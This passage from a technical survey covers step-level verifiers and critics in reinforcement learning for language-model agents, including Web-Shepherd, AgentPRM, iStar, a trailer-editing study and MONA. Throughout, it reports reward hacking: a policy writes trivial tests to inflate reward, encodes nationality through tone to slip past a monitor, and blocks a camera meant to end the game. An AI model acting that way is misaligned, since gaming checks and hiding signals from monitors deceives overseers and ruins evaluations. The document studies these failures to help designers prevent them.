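That need limits where online updating can help. If wrong solutions pass the outcome check, the verifier learns to reward them. Like conditional reward modelling, it also handles correct answers reached through faulty steps poorly. Gupta and Joshi point out that Cui and colleagues treat matching the known answer as impossible to exploit, although answer checkers make mistakes too. PRIME keeps the verifier up to date with the policy but cannot remove a mismatch between the outcome check and task success.

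Without outcome labels, process verifiers can fail quickly. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the scores of three fixed process verifiers, one of them from Cheng and colleagues' work on the worst-step reward. In all three runs, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0 and 2.2% within 30 to 40 steps. With Cheng and colleagues' verifier, accuracy first rose to 55.2% at step 20, then fell to zero around step 40.

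### When to recheck, and when to stop

A designer should recheck the verifier before training on a new task, even if it worked well on the last one, and again whenever the problems become harder or the rules of the task change. How often to check during a run depends on what else is in the reward. If the verifier supplies the whole reward, checking every 10 steps for the first 100 is reasonable, since the run that reached zero by step 40 would have passed a single check at step 20. If the reward also includes outcome rewards, checking every 50 steps may be enough, with an extra check if solution length or repetition changes suddenly.

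Automatic methods use a similar schedule. *EvoRS* (2026), a system for open-ended tasks, reviews its whole reward system after a fixed number of policy updates. It uses the current policy's responses to decide whether to change the reward.

The sample should come from the current policy and from problems kept out of training. Two hundred wrong solutions, each to a different problem, is a useful sample size because it keeps the standard error of the rejection rate below 4 percentage points. A policy that solves 80% of its problems has to attempt about 1,000 to produce that many wrong solutions. The designer should add correct solutions to the same problems to measure selection error, and have people read some of the correct solutions for faulty reasoning that an outcome check would miss. If the verifier estimates the chance of success, the designer can use fresh rollouts from the current policy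 to measure how much of the error comes from the change of policy.

The solutions whose scores have risen the most deserve a separate check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared a training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models, focusing on criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of these new credits that the panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200, while one trained on a stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

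The labels from a recheck can also help repair the run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses correctness labels for a sample of responses to correct the policy update, and reports that this reversed a decline in a language model whose verifier reward was rising. In a study of self-graded training that Gupta and Joshi describe, labelling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

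The table gives a rule for acting on the results. Its thresholds are judgement calls because these studies did not test such a rule.

| Result of the recheck | Action |
|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy rises and selection error is unchanged | Continue |
| Selection error rises by more than two standard errors | Pause, retrain the verifier on the policy's recent solutions and test it on others |
| Accuracy rises on the training problems but not on held-out ones | Train briefly with correct labels on the same problems; if held-out accuracy then rises, repair the verifier, otherwise change the problems |
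| Held-out accuracy is more than two standard errors below its best value | Stop and return to the best checkpoint |
| Selection error is close to 0.5 after retraining | Stop using the verifier |

The comparison with the best checkpoint should use the same problems each time. With two separate samples of 500 problems and accuracy of about 45%, the scores would have to differ by more than 6 points to exceed two standard errors. If both checkpoints attempt the same 500 problems and 60 results differ between them, the standard error of the difference is √60/500, or 1.5 points, so a fall of just over 3 points is enough to stop the run.

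## Scoring the actions of agents

An agent is a language model that acts on something outside its own text, for example by searching a website, clicking a button or editing code. A wrong line of algebra does no harm if the policy corrects it later, but a wrong action can change the environment permanently. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae et al., 2025) gives the example of booking a non-refundable plane ticket. A verifier can choose among eight finished solutions to a mathematics problem, but an agent that books eight tickets has to pay for all of them, so the verifier has to judge each action before the agent takes it.

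The effects of an action are also uncertain and may appear only much later. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, points out that an agent can't list its possible future states, which makes beam search impractical. Rollouts are harder too, because estimating the chance of success after an action requires returning the environment to that exact point and letting the policy continue. Resetting the environment this way is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website.

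### A purchase in ten actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a white 65-watt charger for less than $30. The shop sells 45-watt and 65-watt versions on the same page, with 45 watts selected by default. A language-model judge scores how sensible each action looks, and the policy starts with a 50% chance of success. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Judge's score | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
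|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for "white charger 65 W" | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 2. Filter for prices below $30 | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 3. Sort by customer rating | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4. Open the first product | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5. Read the description | 0.8 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 6. Look at the photos | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 7. Select white | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 8. Add the charger to the basket | 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
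| 9. Go to the checkout | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10. Place the order | 0.1 | 0 | −0.10 |

The agent took nine plausible actions, then bought a 45-watt charger with the tenth because it had never selected 65 watts. The judge detected this omission only at the last action, when the order summary showed the wrong version.

The judge's scores add up to 7.9, so a reward that summed them would be higher for this purchase than for a correct one made in five actions, each scored 0.9, even if the correct one also earned an outcome reward of 1. In the progress column, action 8 accounts for most of the failure, but a critic can learn this only if its input shows which version is selected, because adding a charger to the basket can be right or wrong depending on the page. Sorting by rating and looking at the photos are sensible, but they add nothing to the chance of success.

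Outcome-only training would penalise all ten actions equally, and it can also reinforce bad ones. If 65 watts had been the default selection, the agent would have succeeded without checking, and training would have made it more likely to skip the check again. *C3* (2026) calls this "misguided reinforcement".

### Scoring actions against a checklist

Web-Shepherd is a critic for web agents, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues recorded people carrying out tasks on websites. For each recorded action, they sampled alternatives from several models and kept up to five as examples of worse actions, after filtering out some that would also have worked. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task. The critic learned to comment on a proposed action and then mark each subgoal "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". With L subgoals, the score is

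r = (1/L) Σ [ P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress) ]

For the purchase, the checklist might be to find a 65-watt charger, select white, stay below $30 and place the order. At the checkout, a critic that doesn't check the selected version would give a score of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875, while one that does would give 0.625. Both scores are fairly high because the checklist gives a fatal mistake the same weight as any other missing item. The score also measures how much of the task is complete, so a training reward that summed it over a run would encourage the agent to complete most of the list and then wait.

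Kim and colleagues tested the critic by having it score five actions that GPT-4o-mini proposed at each step, with the agent taking the highest-scoring one. With the 8-billion-parameter critic, the agent's success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic and no checklist, it fell to 15.8%. Adding a checklist brought it to 24.2%, about the same as with no critic. GPT-4o-mini as the critic also lowered the success rate of the stronger GPT-4o from 31.5% to 26.7%, so a poor critic can reduce performance even when its scores aren't used for training.

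The team also looked at Web-Shepherd's most common mistakes. It gave low scores to scrolling down a page when the next view would have shown the information the agent needed. It sometimes failed to account for the effects of earlier actions, which led the agent to repeat them. Some of its checklists required a filter that the website didn't have. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so their experiments don't show how a policy would exploit these mistakes.

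### Learning from repeated runs

Choudhury did train a policy on a step-level critic, in a method called AgentPRM. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in at most 30 actions. The policy and the critic were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models. Each round of training had three stages:

1. The policy played 10,000 games, with several attempts at the same task so that different runs would pass through the same situations.
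2. For each situation and action, Choudhury averaged the discounted outcomes of all the runs that contained them, then trained the critic to predict this average.
3. The critic ranked actions that the policy proposed, and DPO made the preferred ones more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to the one from the previous round, because the critic had learned only from that policy's games.

If 20 runs open the same cabinet in the same situation and 12 of them complete the task, the target is 0.6 before discounting. Averaging over runs in this way avoids restoring the game to an earlier state, but it only works when situations repeat. On the open web, most situations occur only once, so the target would usually be the result of a single run.

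The success rate on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Letting the critic choose among 16 proposed actions at each step raised the final figure to 91.0%. There was no comparison with a policy trained on outcomes alone, so these results don't show that the critic was better than an outcome reward. The choice of training situations also affected the results. With the same critic, the first round reached 82% instead of 73.9% when half of the situations came from an expert's games.

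Longer training against one critic produced reward hacking. After 400 updates, success fell from 82% to 70% while the critic's score kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this with several critics trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. Agreement between critics is therefore weak evidence that a policy is improving, at least when the critics learned from the same policy's games.

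A second method, InversePRM, replaces outcomes with 10,000 expert demonstrations and trains the critic to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's. The policy's success rate reached 86.6% after two rounds, compared with 63.4% for a policy that only imitated the same demonstrations and 91.0% for the expert. This method helps when no outcome check exists, but the critic now rewards resemblance to the expert, including any habits unrelated to success.

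### Comparing whole runs

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the missing comparison with outcome-only training. Its method, iStar, adapts PRIME's implicit verifier to agents. It scores whole actions instead of individual tokens and compares the critic's probabilities with those of the previous policy instead of a fixed reference model.

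An outcome check sorts the policy's runs into better and worse ones, and the critic learns from pairs with one of each. Training minimises −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻), where R⁺ and R⁻ are the total rewards of the better and the worse run. For example, if the totals are 0.7 and −0.8, the predicted probability that the better run is preferred is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

Suppose two agents search for the charger in the same way, but only one then selects 65 watts. The shared actions contribute the same amount to R⁺ and R⁻ and cancel, so the critic learns only from what follows. In practice, the agents also write out their reasoning before each action, so two runs are rarely identical and the cancellation is only partial. The critic may then credit a harmless difference in wording.

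iStar computes one advantage from the outcomes and another from the step rewards, normalises each separately, and adds them with a weight. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds. WebShop is a simulated shop in which the agent has to buy a product that fits an instruction, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each run with the average of the others.

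| Training | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

The gain over the better outcome-only method was 6.4 points on WebShop and 5.4 on Sokoban. These figures use each run's best validation score, so they would not show a later decline. In a single-seed test on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before normalising gave 81.3%, compared with 89.1% for computing their advantages separately and 76.6% for using outcomes alone.

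The method also worked in simulated conversations, where GPT-4o judged on a ten-point scale how well the agent achieved its goal. On the hard scenarios, scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16. These are gains of about 2% and 7%, although the paper reports them as 14% and 48%.

### A critic that kept an agent from finishing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a case in which a critic misled the agent. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with GRPO. The tasks ranged from selecting shots to the "fine cut", which adds sound and transitions and takes the untrained model 87 turns on average. One Gemini model scored each action after seeing its immediate result, and a different Gemini model helped to judge the finished work. The advantage of an action was

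outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

where the step advantage compares the action's score with those of other runs at the same turn. In one run λ stayed at 0.5. In another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

| Training | Shot selection | Fine cut | All tasks | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
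| Fixed λ | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Falling λ | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the step scores kept rising while the outcome reward declined after update 30. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often ran out of its budget before submitting anything. Each further look at the footage was sensible, and the step advantage rewarded it without accounting for the turns it used.

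The outcome advantage should have discouraged this, but it disappears when every run in a group hits the limit and scores zero. This may explain why the agent didn't recover.

The critic was still useful early in training and on the longest task, where even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-cut runs contained a more even mixture of good and bad actions than runs on the other tasks, so a single advantage for the whole run gave the agent less information. However, they chose the interval for reducing λ after seeing the first run fail, and a designer with a different task would have to find a different interval.

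### Rewarding approval instead of results

All these critics are supposed to increase task success. Sometimes a designer has a reason to train on something else, because an agent may find a plan that scores well on every available measure of success but that nobody would want, and its overseers may be unable to recognize such a plan.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets the reward only by combining two or more actions. Scoring each step doesn't prevent this if training also credits each action with later rewards, because the agent then learns actions that look good but also set up a hack.

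MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits an action only with its own reward, so the return Gₜ becomes rₜ. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer may be a person or a model, but must not base the approval on what happens after the action. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see in advance why each action is useful.

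One of the team's experiments shows the difference. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward was 0.1 times the test score plus the share of the agent's own tests that its program passed. If the program passes 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and all the tests are correct, the trivial set earns 0.4 more reward.

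| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to test-writing, ordinary training | Credit to test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them.

### What MONA prevented and what it cost

This happened in the experiment, over ten seeds. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer. It earned high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the agent earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back training carried them.

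In the second environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent passed the nationality on through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with doubt. When the team changed only the nationality in the applications, this agent's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent's accuracy didn't change, and it did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

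The monitor contributed little to this result. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the sign of its reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the outcome was much the same. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence about short-sighted training but only weak evidence that an overseer's approval can guide an agent.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the team added noise to the approval, an agent trained with no lookahead completed the task less reliably. Agents then had to be trained to look further ahead, but those trained to look too far ahead blocked the camera again.

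An agent trained with MONA misses strategies whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can match the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, and do at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the success the expert could expect after each action. Real approval will be less accurate than either. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct the reward.

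### Approval won by appearance

The overseer can still be wrong, or the agent can learn to impress the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues show that a MONA agent has no reason to set up later rewards, but it still has a reason to influence the approval of its current action. They accept that MONA won't stop an agent from flattering users or from writing a program that just lists the expected test answers, since each takes only one action.

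Such hacks are common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scored each of an agent's replies in conversations with a simulated user. The scores rose throughout training, but results on a separate benchmark improved and then declined. The policy had learned to ask several questions at once and to offer lists of options. It used the same tricks when trained only on single replies, so the tricks didn't require planning across turns, and MONA would not have prevented them.

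Farquhar and colleagues reply that a hack within one action is usually easier to notice than one spread over many, and that the designer can make the steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Other methods can then improve the overseer's judgement. This argument is reasonable when the hack is a trivial test or a blocked camera, but less convincing for the trailer-editing agent, whose actions were individually fine but too numerous. Smaller steps would not have helped. The overseer would have had to look at the history and disapprove of the fortieth inspection because the agent was running out of turns.

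Checking what happens next can make approval more accurate, but it can also bring back the hack that MONA prevents. When the team let a fixed model make the decision in the loan environment and used its result as the approval, the agent learned to influence that model through the tone of the summary. A critic like Choudhury's would have the same weakness, because it learns from the results of earlier runs. Designers who want MONA's protection have to accept approval that predicts success less accurately.

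### Accidental and chosen mismatch

In the trailer-editing experiment, the mismatch between step scores and success was accidental. To establish such a mismatch, a designer needs an independent measure of success that falls while the score rises, and evidence that the score causes the fall. Zhao and colleagues had both, since most of the unfinished runs disappeared when they reduced the critic's weight.

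A deliberate mismatch needs different evidence, because the designer may have accepted a lower success rate in exchange for preventing something else. The designer should say before training what the mismatch is meant to prevent, and measure that directly. Farquhar and colleagues measured it by changing the nationality in the loan applications. They also trained an agent in the ordinary way, which showed that the hack would otherwise have occurred. They could do this because they had built the hack into the environment. When overseers can't recognise the hack, which is the case MONA is meant for, the designer has to rely on constructed tests like these and hope that they resemble the real task.

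The drawbacks of a reward need measuring too. Suppose a designer rewards the shopping agent for asking the user to confirm the product before it pays. Over 100 tasks for each version, correct purchases fall from 85 to 80 because some users don't answer, and wrong purchases fall from 15 to 4. The fall in wrong purchases is 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that confirmation prevents them. The fall in correct purchases is less than one standard error, so the designer doesn't yet know how much confirmation reduces them, if at all. With 1,000 tasks for each version, the same 5-point fall would be 2.9 standard errors.
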